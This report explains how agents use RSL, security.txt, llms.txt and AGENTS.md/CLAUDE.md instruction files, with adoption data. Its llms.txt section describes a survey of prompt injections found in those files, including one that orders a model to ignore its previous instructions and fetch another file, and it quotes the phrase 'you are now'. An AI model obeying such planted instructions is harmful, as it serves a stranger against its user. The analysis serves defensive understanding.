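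The RSL format can express an offer as well as a refusal. The RSL (2025) draft has separate elements for permitted uses, prohibited uses, payment and legal statements. In the example on the project's home page, the owner permits AI training on the whole site in return for a subscription. The specification also lets owners announce their terms in a header, a news feed or a page's code.

RSL requires all crawlers to follow the License line before they access or process a site's content, but a crawler that doesn't support RSL will probably skip the line. The terms also bind an AI company only if it needs the owner's permission. Someone who copies a whole software library into a product almost always needs permission. But if fair use covers training a model on a web page, the company can train on it without accepting the owner's price. An RSL file may have more effect in the European Union, where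 a machine-readable refusal could count as a reservation of rights against text and data mining.

RSL's listed supporters include Reddit, Yahoo, Cloudflare and Ziff Davis, the publisher whose robots.txt claim against OpenAI failed, but few publishers have adopted it so far. IPTC's *RSL — License* reports the License line on only 2 of 502 publishers' sites, those of *Bild* and *The Guardian*. Far more of the sites IPTC checks disallow GPTBot completely, probably because an owner can refuse with a rule that crawlers already support, while an offer has little effect until an AI company's software checks for it.

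### The fields of security.txt

People who find a security flaw in a website often can't work out whom to tell. An organization can publish this information in a small file called security.txt. Foudil and Shafranovich, in *RFC 9116*, set out the format, which the IETF published in 2022 as an informational document rather than an official internet standard. A short file might look like this:

```
# Please report security problems here
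Contact: mailto:security@example.com
Contact: https://example.com/report
Expires: 2027-06-30T00:00:00Z
Canonical: https://example.com/.well-known/security.txt
Policy: https://example.com/disclosure-policy.html
Encryption: https://example.com/pgp-key.txt
```

The required Contact field gives an email address, phone number or web page for reports, and an owner who lists several puts the preferred one first. The Expires field, also required, gives the date after which nobody should rely on the file. The recommended date is less than a year ahead. Policy links to a page about how the organization handles reports. Encryption links to a key for encrypting messages, so that outsiders cannot read about a flaw before the organization fixes it. The key itself must not appear in the file.

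The Canonical field in security.txt lists the addresses where the file belongs. A reader should not trust the contents if they fetched the file from an address that is not on the list. This check detects a file copied to the wrong site, but not a newly forged one, because the forger can list the address where they host it.

Other optional fields cover preferred languages, acknowledgments of past reporters, and security jobs. IANA's *security.txt Fields* (2021), the official registry, now also includes fields for machine-readable security advisories and for whether the organization may pay for reports.

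Lines that begin with "#" are comments and can contain any text, including a message to AI agents. Software written for the format skips comments, and Foudil and Shafranovich require researchers to ignore any field they do not support. An agent that loads the whole file into its context window loses this protection, because the model also reads the comments and unsupported fields. Its developer could restore most of the protection by having ordinary code parse the file and pass only the known fields to the model.

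### Evidence that the file is genuine

A security.txt file has a fixed location, /.well-known/security.txt, and the server must deliver it over HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. HTTPS also lets a visitor check that the file came from the domain in the address and that nobody altered it on the way. However, some websites let users create their own pages, and a user might take over that location, so Foudil and Shafranovich advise such sites to reserve it.

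A security.txt file applies only to the domain it came from, so a file at example.com does not cover shop.example.com, or vice versa. It may also apply to the organization's products and services.

For stronger proof, the RFC recommends an OpenPGP signature. The owner signs the text with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the text has not changed since. The reader still has to establish that the key belongs to the organization. If the reader gets the key from the same website, an attacker who controls the site can replace the file, the signature and the key. A key saved earlier or obtained elsewhere would reveal the change. For the same reason, signed instruction files for agents need an independent source for their keys.

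An attacker might tamper with security.txt to divert reports and learn about flaws before the owner does. Foudil and Shafranovich advise owners to monitor the file. They advise researchers to check its signature and any historical records before using it, and not to use it if it looks suspicious. They also do not recommend relying on it to tell an owner about a break-in, because the intruder may have changed the contact details. If the information is outdated, reports may go to the wrong people or never arrive, so having no file may be better than having an outdated one.

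Under the RFC, no one should infer permission to test a site for flaws from the presence of a security.txt file, or a ban on testing from its absence. An organization that allows testing can say so in its disclosure policy. An agent looking for weaknesses on a user's behalf therefore has to find that permission before it starts, and a contact address is not enough. An agent that finds a flaw by accident can use the address to report it, though the user should normally decide whether to send a report. The RFC also warns that publishing the file may attract spam and automated reports that no person has checked, a problem agents could easily add to.

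### How many sites have a valid file

Few websites publish security.txt. HTTP Archive's 2025 web survey found the file on 1.8 percent of desktop sites, up from 1 percent in 2024, and found robots.txt on 81 percent. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security found the same 1.8 percent share for security.txt among German websites, according to famesystems' *Only 1.8 Percent* (2026). Helme's *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (2026) counted valid files on 9,927 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded, or 1.2 percent. That count was only about 10 percent higher than in 2022.

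Many security.txt files have errors. URIports' *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025) found the file on 12,510 of the top million domains, but only 44 percent of those domains met the RFC's requirements. The expiry date was missing on 45 percent and had already passed on another 13 percent. Canonical addresses did not match in 26 percent of cases. Only 11 percent had a signature, and half of those signatures passed validation. In HTTP Archive's data, 25 percent of the files lacked an expiry date and only 2 percent had a signature. An agent that required a valid signature would therefore reject almost every security.txt file it found.

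Adoption of security.txt is much higher among Germany's largest companies. Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025), in *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, checked the 40 companies in the country's main stock index. Ten had the file in 2023 and 35 had it by January 2025. New EU security laws may have contributed. Two of the eight companies that answered the researchers' questionnaire mentioned legal compliance, and one of these had put up the file while still building a full reporting program. The researchers could not determine what caused the increase, and thought their own messages might have raised awareness.

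The researchers' attempts to contact the companies also provide some evidence that a published address is useful. They emailed 36 security teams, using addresses they had found for ten and guessing the other 26 by putting "security@" in front of the company's domain. Twelve of the emails to guessed addresses bounced. All four completed questionnaires from this round came from the ten addresses they had found.

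### The three older signals compared

The four questions from the start of the report have different answers for each kind of file.

| Question | robots.txt | License file | security.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write it? | Whoever controls the site | Anyone who can edit the repository, though only the copyright owner can grant permission | Whoever controls the domain, with an optional signature as further proof |
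| What does it cover? | Fetching pages from one site | Copying, changing and distributing the code | Reporting flaws in one domain, and sometimes in the owner's products |
| What does a missing file mean? | Crawlers may fetch anything | Nobody has general permission to reuse the code | No published contact, and neither permission nor a ban on testing |
| Why would anyone comply? | Custom and mutual benefit, plus EU commitments for training crawlers | Copyright law | The person reporting a flaw wants to reach the right team |

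Crawler developers could accept robots.txt without knowing much about the site owner, because even a hostile file can do little harm.

License files rely on standard wording as well as on courts. Thousands of projects use the same few texts, so a developer who understands the MIT license can recognize it in the next project. The developer can also spot an unusual clause easily by comparing the file with the standard version. An agent can make the same comparison, which is safer than interpreting each license from scratch.

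A security.txt file's fixed location and use of HTTPS give a reader fair evidence of its source, and its expiry date indicates whether the owner still maintains it. Following the file usually carries little risk, because the reader already wanted to contact the owner. The risk is greater when reporting a serious flaw, because the report would be valuable to an attacker. The sender can first confirm the address through another channel or begin with a message that leaves out the technical details.

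## llms.txt as a website's guide for language models

An agent that is allowed to visit a site and reuse its code still has to work out which pages to read. To help, the site's owner can provide llms.txt, a Markdown file that introduces the site and links to its most useful pages. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed the format in September 2024.

*/llms.txt* (Howard, 2024) begins with a problem programmers had when loading a software library's documentation into a language model. Including every page could exceed the context window, and choosing pages meant guessing which ones mattered. Howard proposed letting the site's authors choose, since they know the material best.

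The first version did not specify how software should use the file. Howard's own tool copied the linked pages into one long document for the model. By August 2026, when Howard published *The /llms.txt file, v2*, agents routinely opened web pages themselves. The new version is designed for agents that consult the file when they need something and then follow only the relevant links.

### From the file to the right page

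The title is the only required part. A short summary may follow, formatted as a quotation, and then any amount of explanatory text without headings. The rest of the file consists of lists of links under headings, and each link can have a note about the page it leads to. A file for an invented Python library might look like this:

```
# Tidepool

> Tidepool is a Python library for reading tide tables.

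Version 3 replaced load() with open_table().

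## Guides

- [Quick start](https://example.com/docs/start.md): Install the library
- [Time zones](https://example.com/docs/zones.md): Convert local times to UTC

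## Optional

- [Release history](https://example.com/docs/history.md)
```

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to convert some tide times to UTC with Tidepool. The agent opens the documentation at example.com/docs/, and the server sends this header with the page:

```
Link: </docs/llms.txt>; rel="describedby"
```

"describedby" is a link relation, a standard label for how one web address relates to another. Here it means that /docs/llms.txt describes the page. The agent fetches that file and learns that load() no longer exists. It then opens the page on time zones and writes the code without reading the quick start or the release history.

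*Changes* (2026) explains that Howard added link relations in version 2 because users of the first version kept asking how an agent could find the file without guessing. One relation points to the file, and a second, "alternate", points to a Markdown copy of the current page. Site owners can put both links in a header or in the page's HTML. Either way, a browsing tool that returns only the page's visible text will drop them, so the agent's developer has to make sure the tool passes them to the model.

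An llms.txt file covers all pages under its path. The Tidepool file covers everything in /docs/, while a file at the top of the site covers the whole site. If both exist, the agent should use the more specific one. Version 1 allowed files in subfolders but didn't define what they covered.

The "Optional" heading has also changed. In version 1, programs that assembled the linked pages could automatically leave out the links under it. In version 2, the heading is only a convention for marking links that an agent can skip when short of space.

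### Who can speak for a path

security.txt belongs in /.well-known/, a folder that a web standard reserves for files like it. Howard decided against using that folder because it exists only at the top level of a host, and many authors control less than a whole host. Someone who publishes a project's website on GitHub Pages, for example, can add files to the project's folder but not to the host's /.well-known/.

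Under Howard's rule, anyone who can publish at a path can describe that path. This works well on shared hosts, where a project's authors know its pages better than the host does. The rule about specific files keeps the host's general description from overriding the authors' description.

However, the location of an llms.txt file proves less about who controls the site than the location of a security.txt file does. Suppose a university lets students publish pages at addresses such as example.edu/~kim/. A file at example.edu/~kim/llms.txt comes from whoever controls that folder, which may be just one student, even though the university's name is in the address. The student has no authority to describe the admissions pages. Before relying on the file's description of a page, an agent can check that the page's address is within the file's folder.

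Sites that accept uploads can protect security.txt by reserving a single address, but an llms.txt file can be valid in any folder, so they would have to reserve that file name everywhere.

The links in the file may also lead to other websites. Howard's example, the file for a library called FastHTML, links to GitHub. The library's developers have recommended those pages, but other people may control them and can change them later. The format also has no expiry date or signature, so an agent can't easily tell whether anyone still maintains the list.

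### What 584,107 files contain

The largest study of what these files contain is *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a free archive of the web. For its July crawl, Common Crawl randomly sampled about 5.2 million hosts that it had recently fetched without problems and added each one's /llms.txt address. It also added a sample of 1.8 million addresses for llms-full.txt, an unofficial companion file that holds the full text of a site, and about 43,000 addresses where its two previous crawls had found one of the files.

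The crawl recorded an outcome for 6.6 million addresses. About 70 percent returned a 404 error, and almost 20 percent returned a successful response. Fewer than half of the successful responses contained a text file, another 40 percent were ordinary web pages, which some sites return for any unknown address, and 11 percent were the site's robots.txt file. After removing 14,191 empty files, Common Crawl had 584,107 files to analyze.

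About 12 percent of the /llms.txt addresses returned a text file. Other estimates of adoption vary widely because they cover different sites. HTTP Archive's 2025 survey found the file on roughly 2 percent of sites. According to PPC Land (2026), the content-checking company Originality.ai counted 36,120 files in May 2026 across the more than 3 million websites it follows, up from 4,088 in June 2025. Another study found the file at 37 of the Fortune 500 companies in March 2026.

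Much of this growth has little to do with site owners' decisions. Common Crawl found that software had produced 68 percent of the files from templates. Some programs sign their output, and others include a recognizable feature, such as a particular web address. To find the rest, the researchers removed the parts that vary between sites, such as titles, links and numbers, and looked for files whose remaining text was identical.

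Wix, a service for building websites, produced 41 percent of all the files. Its template includes the address of a service that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to outside tools, which is largely why almost 45 percent of the files mention MCP. A Wix file therefore works partly as a service listing, a use that Howard's specification does not mention. An agent that calls such a service does more than open a page, because it uses a tool that a third party runs.

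Other companies interpreted the format differently. All in One SEO, a plugin for the WordPress publishing system, generated 73,136 of the files. None has a summary, and half have at least 138 links, so they resemble a sitemap, the full list of pages that a site gives to search engines. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, puts a short file on unused domains. Nearly all of these files have a title and a summary but no links, and the text advertises the domain for sale.

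Half of the files have the full structure of title, summary and lists of links. But only 33 percent have a note on any link, and 23 percent have no links at all, which defeats the main purpose of the format. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt*, the full report on the study, gives a median length of 737 tokens, easily short enough for an agent to read. The largest file has 3.3 million tokens, more than many models can take in at once. About 1.4 percent of the files show signs that somebody pasted them from a chatbot without editing them, such as the placeholder "[Insert company name]".

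These findings make it harder to tell whose instructions an llms.txt file contains. An agent that opens the file on a bakery's website may be reading text written by Wix, and the baker may not know the file exists. The file can still be accurate about opening hours or the location of a menu, but it is poor evidence that the baker has decided anything about AI agents.

### Policies in the wrong file

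Howard's format has no fields for rules, but 6.6 percent of the files contain policy language anyway. Rate limits are the most common kind, at 3 percent, followed by copyright notices and demands for citation. Most of these policies are in ordinary prose, but several hundred files use robots.txt syntax and others use YAML, a format for settings files. Only 745 files explicitly allow AI training, and only 342 explicitly prohibit it.

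About 1,570 llms.txt files name a particular crawler. Common Crawl examined the 399 that mention its own crawler, CCBot, and found that 90 allowed it access, 32 denied it, and the rest were unclear. On 17 August 2026, the researchers checked the robots.txt files of the 32 sites that had denied access. One server refused the request because of a rate limit. None of the other 31 blocked CCBot outright. Five named CCBot only to allow it, eleven named it and closed off a few paths, and fifteen did not restrict it at all.

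This result is less surprising than it seems because of how the sites were sampled. Common Crawl honors robots.txt and chose hosts it had recently fetched without problems, so the sample would normally exclude a site that blocked CCBot completely. The check therefore can't show how often owners who refuse a crawler in llms.txt also refuse it in robots.txt, but it does identify 31 sites where the refusal in llms.txt had no match in robots.txt.

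One of them, proform.com, has a section in its llms.txt on the status of its robots.txt file as of June 2026, which lists CCBot as blocked. In August, the site's actual robots.txt didn't mention CCBot and allowed all crawlers.

Common Crawl concludes that publishers who write opt-outs in llms.txt "have not opted out". This is correct for a crawler that takes its rules only from robots.txt. But an agent that reads llms.txt with a language model can understand the refusal, and may also detect that it conflicts with the site's robots.txt. The opt-out may reflect what the owner wants, or a chatbot or plugin may have added it by mistake.

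### Text aimed at the model

Common Crawl also searched for text meant to influence the model and sorted it into three grades. The mildest was steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, which appeared in 3,793 files. Another 102 files had promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the owner's product or not to mention competitors. These are a hard case for agents because they resemble both advertising and manipulation. Ten files matched the most severe grade, classic prompt injections.

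The researchers read all ten and judged six to be false alarms. Two came from an engineer's blog about how language models work, and one from a software library's documentation. All three contained the special markers that separate chat messages because they were explaining those markers. The other three had the harmless words "you are now" in a page description.

The remaining four were genuine, though none looks like a serious crime. A security researcher had set up one as a clearly labeled trap for AI systems. Another contained a request for the reader to become a catgirl, and a third was a joke about poisoning crawlers' logs. The fourth, at jrwren.dev, was titled "LLM Training Policy" and contained orders for the model to ignore its previous instructions, bark like a dog, and fetch a second file from the same site. The last order is the most worrying because an agent that obeyed it would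 read more text chosen by the author.

Common Crawl treats its counts as lower bounds. It searched for fixed phrases, which can miss injections and also match unrelated text. An early version of its search for gambling spam matched appointment slots, a football manager named Slot and a Danish castle, Frederiksborg Slot. The search would probably have missed an injection written in ordinary business language, just as the carefully worded emails described earlier were hard for a detector to recognize. A server could also have sent CCBot a clean file and AI agents a different one.

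An llms.txt file can do harm even if it contains no instructions. For instance, a link to a page with false payment details could do more damage than an injected instruction to bark. The low number of blatant injections found so far is mildly reassuring, but any given file could still be untrustworthy.

### Does anyone read it?

Howard writes in *Changes* that coding agents use llms.txt files "reliably". Linehan (2026) found in *We Analyzed 137K Sites* that 97 percent of the files in her study got no requests in May 2026.

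Linehan works for Ahrefs, which sells software for search marketing. The study covered 137,210 domains that use the company's analytics service, and 28 percent, about 38,000, had a valid llms.txt file. Linehan considers this share an upper limit for the wider web because Ahrefs customers tend to be technical and interested in search engines. Only about 1,100 of the files received any requests, and those files received roughly 22,000 requests in total.

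Bots made 96 percent of those requests, but most had nothing to do with AI assistants. Tools that audit websites for search performance made 22 percent. Another 12 percent came from programs that check or study llms.txt itself, including a crawler named "prompt-injection-survey". Named AI bots together made 19.5 percent. Of these, agents and the services that support them made 2,302 requests, or about two that month for each file that anyone requested. Bots that fetch pages for AI search engines made 233. These counts may overstate use, since a program can fetch a file without using it.

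Howard and Linehan are talking about different populations. Howard's claim is about coding agents, and version 2 notes that the format is most common in software documentation. Linehan counted every kind of website, including shops and marketing sites that a coding agent has little reason to visit. Documentation is a small part of the total. Common Crawl could trace only 0.5 percent of its files to documentation platforms, although the files whose producer it could not identify probably include more. If documentation accounts for only a few percent of all llms.txt files, coding agents could use most of those while 97 percent of the total went unread.

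This would reconcile the two claims, but neither source establishes it. Howard gives no request counts. Linehan did not separate documentation sites from other sites, and lists the question for further research.

Figures from documentation sites offer some support for Howard. Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, examined a week of server logs from 25 such sites in 2025. Klubochkina and Turner report that the median site had 14 visits to llms.txt and 79 to llms-full.txt, and that most of the visits to llms-full.txt came from ChatGPT. Mintlify has an interest in the format's success because it developed llms-full.txt with Anthropic, according to the company's Tiffany Chen. Fourteen visits a week is modest, but more than most files in Linehan's study got in a month.

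Evil Martians' blog had far fewer AI readers for these files. It received 593 requests for llms.txt and llms-full.txt in September and October 2026. Named AI assistants made 47 of them, including 43 by Claude Code after a person had pointed it at the site. More than half of all agent reads on the site in those months were of Markdown pages, nearly all by Claude Code, which asks for that format in a header. So even a coding agent that reads a site heavily may almost never open its llms.txt.

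Klubochkina and Turner also cite a 30-day audit of sites that run on Adobe's publishing system. It counted 22,494 requests for llms.txt, 258 of them from verifiable AI agents. No request for another page listed llms.txt as its referrer. This suggests that visitors did not follow the links in the file, although a program does not have to disclose where it found an address.

Mintlify tested whether llms.txt helps an agent once the agent has it. *The state of docs traffic* (Yang, 2026) describes 2,400 runs in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex answered questions about 20 documentation sites. With ordinary web pages, the agents averaged 2.23 "page not found" errors per retrieval request because they guessed addresses that did not exist. With Markdown pages, the average was 1.42. When the Markdown pages also linked to llms.txt or included its full text, the average fell to 0.11.

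A list of real addresses should reduce bad guesses, so the result is plausible. But Mintlify sells a service that generates the file, and Yang mainly measures failed requests rather than the accuracy of the answers. The researchers also gave the agents the file or a link to it, so the result provides little evidence about whether agents would look for one themselves.

Linehan's data suggests that AI tools fetch an llms.txt file only when a link, an index or a user leads them to it. People sometimes typed in the address of an llms.txt file that did not exist, but no AI bot in the study ever requested such a file. The link relations in version 2 could help AI tools find the file, but Howard introduced them three months after the period Linehan studied.

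### Google's two answers

Google has given site owners seemingly conflicting advice. Its guide to AI features in Search lists llms.txt among the things owners can ignore, because Google Search "itself doesn't use them". Yet Lighthouse, a tool from Google's Chrome team that checks websites for technical problems, now looks for the file. Google's *llms.txt*, the help page for that check, warns that without the file, agents may spend more time working out a site's structure.

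The Lighthouse check is less demanding than this warning suggests. It flags a site only if the server returns an error when Lighthouse tries to fetch the file. If the file is missing, Lighthouse marks the check as not applicable, since the file is optional. Lighthouse also accounts for very little of the traffic to llms.txt, making only 22 of the requests in Linehan's data.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different activities. Google's *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* (2026) distinguishes agents that search the web from agents that use a website. It advises the usual search optimization for the first group, while the Lighthouse check is for the second. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s llms.txt Guidance Depends On Which Product You Ask* gives much the same explanation.

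*Google's Mueller Says llms.txt Can't Help LLMs Differentiate Sites* (Southern, 2026) reports that John Mueller, who advises site owners for Google Search, argues that AI systems can't use the file to choose between websites, but sees a narrow role for it once an agent is already on one. The first point makes sense, because any owner can describe their own site as the best source on a subject. Mueller has also called the file a "temporary crutch" that might save coding tools some tokens when they read developer documentation. If agents become good enough at reading ordinary pages, the need for it may disappear.

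### What an agent can rely on

OpenAI and Anthropic also treat llms.txt as a reading aid. Both publish llms.txt files for their own developer documentation but refer site owners to robots.txt for controlling crawlers, according to PPC Land. Howard also distinguishes robots.txt, which is about access, from llms.txt, which provides information when an agent needs it for a user's task. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), which proposes a separate format for rules about interaction, says llms.txt helps agents read a site efficiently but does not help them "interact with it responsibly".

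An llms.txt file therefore helps an agent find pages but doesn't change what it may do there. A link to a page does not override a Disallow rule in robots.txt, and leaving a page out does not make it private. Nor does a link grant permission to reuse a page's content. A copyright owner could include a license in the explanatory text, and about 1,500 of Common Crawl's files do refer to one. But the permission would come from the owner, so an agent would first need evidence that the owner wrote the text. Because two thirds of the files come from templates, the agent should look for a proper license elsewhere on the site.

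An agent doesn't have to follow llms.txt, so it can use the file as loosely as the task requires. It can open the linked page that answers the user's question, skip the rest, and check an important claim against the ordinary version of the page. If the file is missing, out of date or full of advertising, the agent can navigate the site as it would any other, though it will probably open a few more irrelevant pages.

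## AGENTS.md and other instruction files in code repositories

Many code repositories include an instruction file, which has a conventional name and contains directions for agents that work in the repository. The most common is AGENTS.md, a Markdown file that normally sits at the top level. The software that runs a coding agent usually loads the instruction file automatically, before the user's request, whereas an agent reads llms.txt only if something leads it there.

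The format's website, AGENTS.md, calls it a "README for agents", after the README file that introduces a project to people. It has no required fields. The site suggests build and test commands, code style, security considerations and anything else a new teammate would need to know. The developers of Tidepool, the invented tide-table library from the llms.txt example, might write this:

```
# AGENTS.md

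## Commands
- Run tests with `make test`, which first downloads sample tables

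## Boundaries
- Do not edit `stations.py` by hand. Change `stations.csv`
  and run `make stations`.

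## Proposing changes
- Link the issue that the change fixes
```

An agent could probably find Tidepool's tests without help, but it might run them without the sample tables or edit a file that the next build will overwrite. In *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, Kearns (2026) gives the real example of Kubo, a program written in Go, which has an instruction to build it with "make build" because the usual "go build" would leave out settings the program needs. Even an experienced Go programmer could get this wrong. Kearns recommends including an instruction only if it would change what the agent does. Studies have had conflicting results on whether the files improve agents' work overall.

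### From many formats to one

Before AGENTS.md, most coding tools had their own format. Claude Code read CLAUDE.md, and Google's Gemini CLI read GEMINI.md. The code editor Cursor read .cursorrules or a folder of rules, and GitHub Copilot read copilot-instructions.md. A project whose contributors used several tools needed several copies of the same advice. Tessl, a software company, points out that these copies stopped matching as soon as the project changed.

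Accounts of who started AGENTS.md differ. OpenAI (2025) describes it as an internal solution that gave Codex, its coding agent, a predictable place to find a project's conventions. Tessl credits the code-search company Sourcegraph with starting the effort. The format's website lists several tools as collaborators, including Codex, Cursor and Google's Jules. The public project began on 19 August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* page. Nine days later, GitHub announced that Copilot's agent would read the file (*Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*, 2025). The agent also continued to read CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and GitHub's own formats.

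On 9 December 2025, OpenAI donated AGENTS.md to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation. OpenAI had founded the new foundation with Anthropic and the payments company Block, partly so that no single company would control the format. By then, more than 60,000 open-source projects used AGENTS.md, according to OpenAI.

*Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026), an article for the foundation, stresses that no vendor or standards committee imposed the format. It lists Claude Code among the tools that had adopted AGENTS.md by July 2026, but Claude Code users still needed a workaround at that time, such as a CLAUDE.md file that imported AGENTS.md. Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md directly in version 2.1.277, released on 18 September 2026, nine months after Anthropic helped found the organization that maintains the format.

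*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) surveyed 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October 2026. About 22 percent had an AGENTS.md at the top level and 15 percent a CLAUDE.md. Copilot's main file appeared in 4.5 percent, and no other tool's format exceeded 2 percent. Of the 2,388 repositories with both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, 1,540 had a CLAUDE.md that deferred to AGENTS.md, and the reverse was true in 182. Among projects that adopted either file between January and August 2025, 74 percent started with CLAUDE.md, compared with 17 percent of those that have adopted one since May 2026.

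The format has barely changed. The foundation's project page gives no version number, and Kearns's guidance from August 2026 still describes ordinary Markdown with no fixed schema. Berkowitz, a blogger who reviewed the project's repository, lists several proposals for a stricter format. One would define compliance using the standard technical meanings of words such as "must" and "should", and another would add a header to specify which files a rule covers. The format's website includes neither, so each tool's developers still decide how to find, combine and present the files.

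### How Codex loads instructions

*Advanced AGENTS.md Patterns for Monorepos* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex assembles its instructions once, at the start of a session. Codex begins with the user's personal AGENTS.md, in a .codex folder in their home directory. It then works down from the top of the repository to the folder where the user started it. In each folder on this path, it looks for AGENTS.override.md, then AGENTS.md, then any alternative names the user has configured. It uses the first non-empty file and ignores the rest. Finally, it joins the selected files, with the most specific one last.

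*The Codex CLI Instruction Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) puts the default limit for the combined text at 32 KiB, or roughly 5,000 words. The broader files come first, so a very long one at the top of the repository could leave no room for the more specific ones.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, explains how Codex passes a project's instructions to the model. The message roles in a prompt, in decreasing order of priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex sends its rules on file permissions and network access as a developer message. It then sends the project's instructions in a message with the user role, followed by a description of the working directory and the user's request.

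An AGENTS.md loaded this way therefore has the same role as the user's own words, even if a stranger wrote it. A web page the agent fetches arrives as tool output instead. The user role makes sense when the user owns the project, but when the user has just downloaded it, the model can't tell from the role that someone else may have written the file.

When Codex starts, it does not load AGENTS.md files from folders below the working directory. *prompt to read AGENTS.md files (#3122)*, a change to Codex's source code, adds an instruction for the model to check for them when it works in those folders. If the model opens one with a command, the text comes back as tool output. Two AGENTS.md files from the same project can therefore reach the model under different labels, depending on where the user started Codex.

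### How Claude Code loads instructions

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md in the working directory and in every folder above it, even those outside the repository. It loads an organization's centrally managed file first, then the user's personal file, then the project's files from the broadest folder to the most specific. Each folder can also have a CLAUDE.local.md for private notes, which Claude Code adds after that folder's CLAUDE.md. It combines all these files, so none replaces another.

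Files in subfolders load later, when Claude reads or edits something there. This keeps instructions for one part of a large project out of the context window until Claude needs them.

The size limits also depend on when a file loads. At launch, Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md in full if it is 4 MiB or smaller and skips it otherwise. For files that load later, the limit is 40,000 characters for models with a 200,000-token context window and higher for models with larger windows. If a file exceeds that limit, Claude receives only the beginning, with a note to read the rest. Anthropic recommends keeping files under 200 lines because longer ones take up more space in the context window and Claude is less likely to follow them.

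By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if there is no project CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or any folder above it. The user's personal file and the organization's managed file don't prevent it from reading AGENTS.md. A developer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md file for private notes to a project that relies on AGENTS.md will therefore stop Claude Code from reading the project's instructions, perhaps without realizing it. Changing the "Project instructions" setting makes Claude Code read both files.

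Like Codex, Claude Code delivers its instruction file, CLAUDE.md, as a user message after the system prompt, which contains the tool's standing instructions. Anthropic calls these files "context, not enforced configuration". Claude reads them and tries to comply, but may not always succeed, especially if an instruction is vague.

For stronger control, users can write a permission rule, which Claude Code checks before it lets the model act. They can also write a hook, a command that runs at a fixed point, such as before every commit (a saved set of changes). For example, developers who don't want an agent to read a file of passwords can ask it not to in CLAUDE.md, but a permission rule can block the attempt.

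Many developers rely on a written rule alone, sometimes because they have no alternative. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) compared security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. Only about 4 to 16 percent of the rules had a matching control, depending on how strictly a match was defined. The method found about two thirds of the eligible rules, so the true share could be somewhat different. Yan also notes that developers get no feedback on whether any control will enforce a rule they write.

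### When two files and the user disagree

Suppose Tidepool's main AGENTS.md says to run all the tests before finishing a change. The charts folder has its own AGENTS.md, which says to run only the chart tests because the full set takes an hour. A user asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake in charts/legend.py and adds, "Don't run any tests."

The agent should correct the spelling and stop, because under the format's rules an explicit request in the chat overrides the files. The user is the agent's principal and has decided what this job requires, whereas the files contain general advice written before the job existed. If Tidepool belongs to someone else, its maintainers can still reject a change submitted without test results.

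If the user had not mentioned tests, the agent would follow the charts file, because the AGENTS.md closest to the edited file takes precedence. The people who wrote it presumably know more about testing charts than whoever wrote the main file. But their authority covers only the charts folder, so if the agent also edited a file elsewhere in Tidepool, the main file's instruction would apply to that edit, and the agent would have to run the full set of tests.

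Neither tool deletes overridden instructions. Codex could have all three texts in its context window, all with the user role, so the model can't use the role to settle the conflict. It has to apply the order of precedence in Codex's prompt itself, which puts direct instructions first, then more deeply nested files, then broader ones. Anthropic warns that if two files contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily".

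The result can also depend on where the user starts the agent. Codex loads both files if it is started in the charts folder, but if it is started at the top of the repository, it loads only the main file and the model has to look for the other one. Claude Code, started at the top, would add the charts file once Claude opened something in that folder. Augment Code, which makes a competing agent, reports that the editor Zed loads only one instruction file per project and does not search subfolders. An agent in Zed might therefore see the charts file only if it happened to open it. Kearns advises projects with nested files to test them in each tool they rely on because of such differences.

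The website's statement that user prompts "override everything" applies only to conflicts between instructions. A user prompt does not remove a permission rule or let the agent write to a folder that Codex's settings have closed off.

### What projects write in these files

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files, including files for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, from 1,925 repositories that used coding agents. The researchers read a sample of 332 files and sorted the contents into 16 categories. Testing appeared in 76 percent of the sample, details of how to write the code in 71 percent, and the system's architecture in 68 percent. Only 14.8 percent mentioned security, and 14.5 percent mentioned performance.

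A year later, Zarzycki used a language model to sort the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files from the GitHub census into the same categories. The model assigned more categories than human readers had, so Zarzycki adjusted its counts using the earlier study's labels. The table compares the results, leaving out the earlier study's Copilot files.

| Category | Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Zarzycki, adjusted |
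|---|---|---|
| Testing | 83% | 67% |
| Architecture | 71% | 70% |
| Building and running the software | 71% | 49% |
| Development process | 68% | 91% |
| Behavior and role of AI agents | 22% | 71% |
| Security | 17% | 28% |
| Performance | 13% | 15% |

Security seems more common in the newer sample, though most files still don't mention it. This does not show that developers have become more careful, because the two studies chose their repositories differently. Zarzycki required at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, while the earlier study required only five. The adjusted figures are also uncertain. The one for building and running the software could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 61 percent.

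A missing security section in AGENTS.md is not always a fault, since a project may enforce its security rules with automated checks. But an agent cannot treat the absence of a rule as permission to take risks. Unlike robots.txt, the AGENTS.md format does not define what a missing rule means.

Zarzycki also split the files into 341,852 statements and treated each repository's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one set. The median set had 818 words, and 98 percent of sets contained at least one rule. On average, rules made up about half of a repository's statements, and the rest were descriptions and references, such as lists of commands. The most common specific subject was checking the work before declaring it finished, and half of the repositories had a rule about it.

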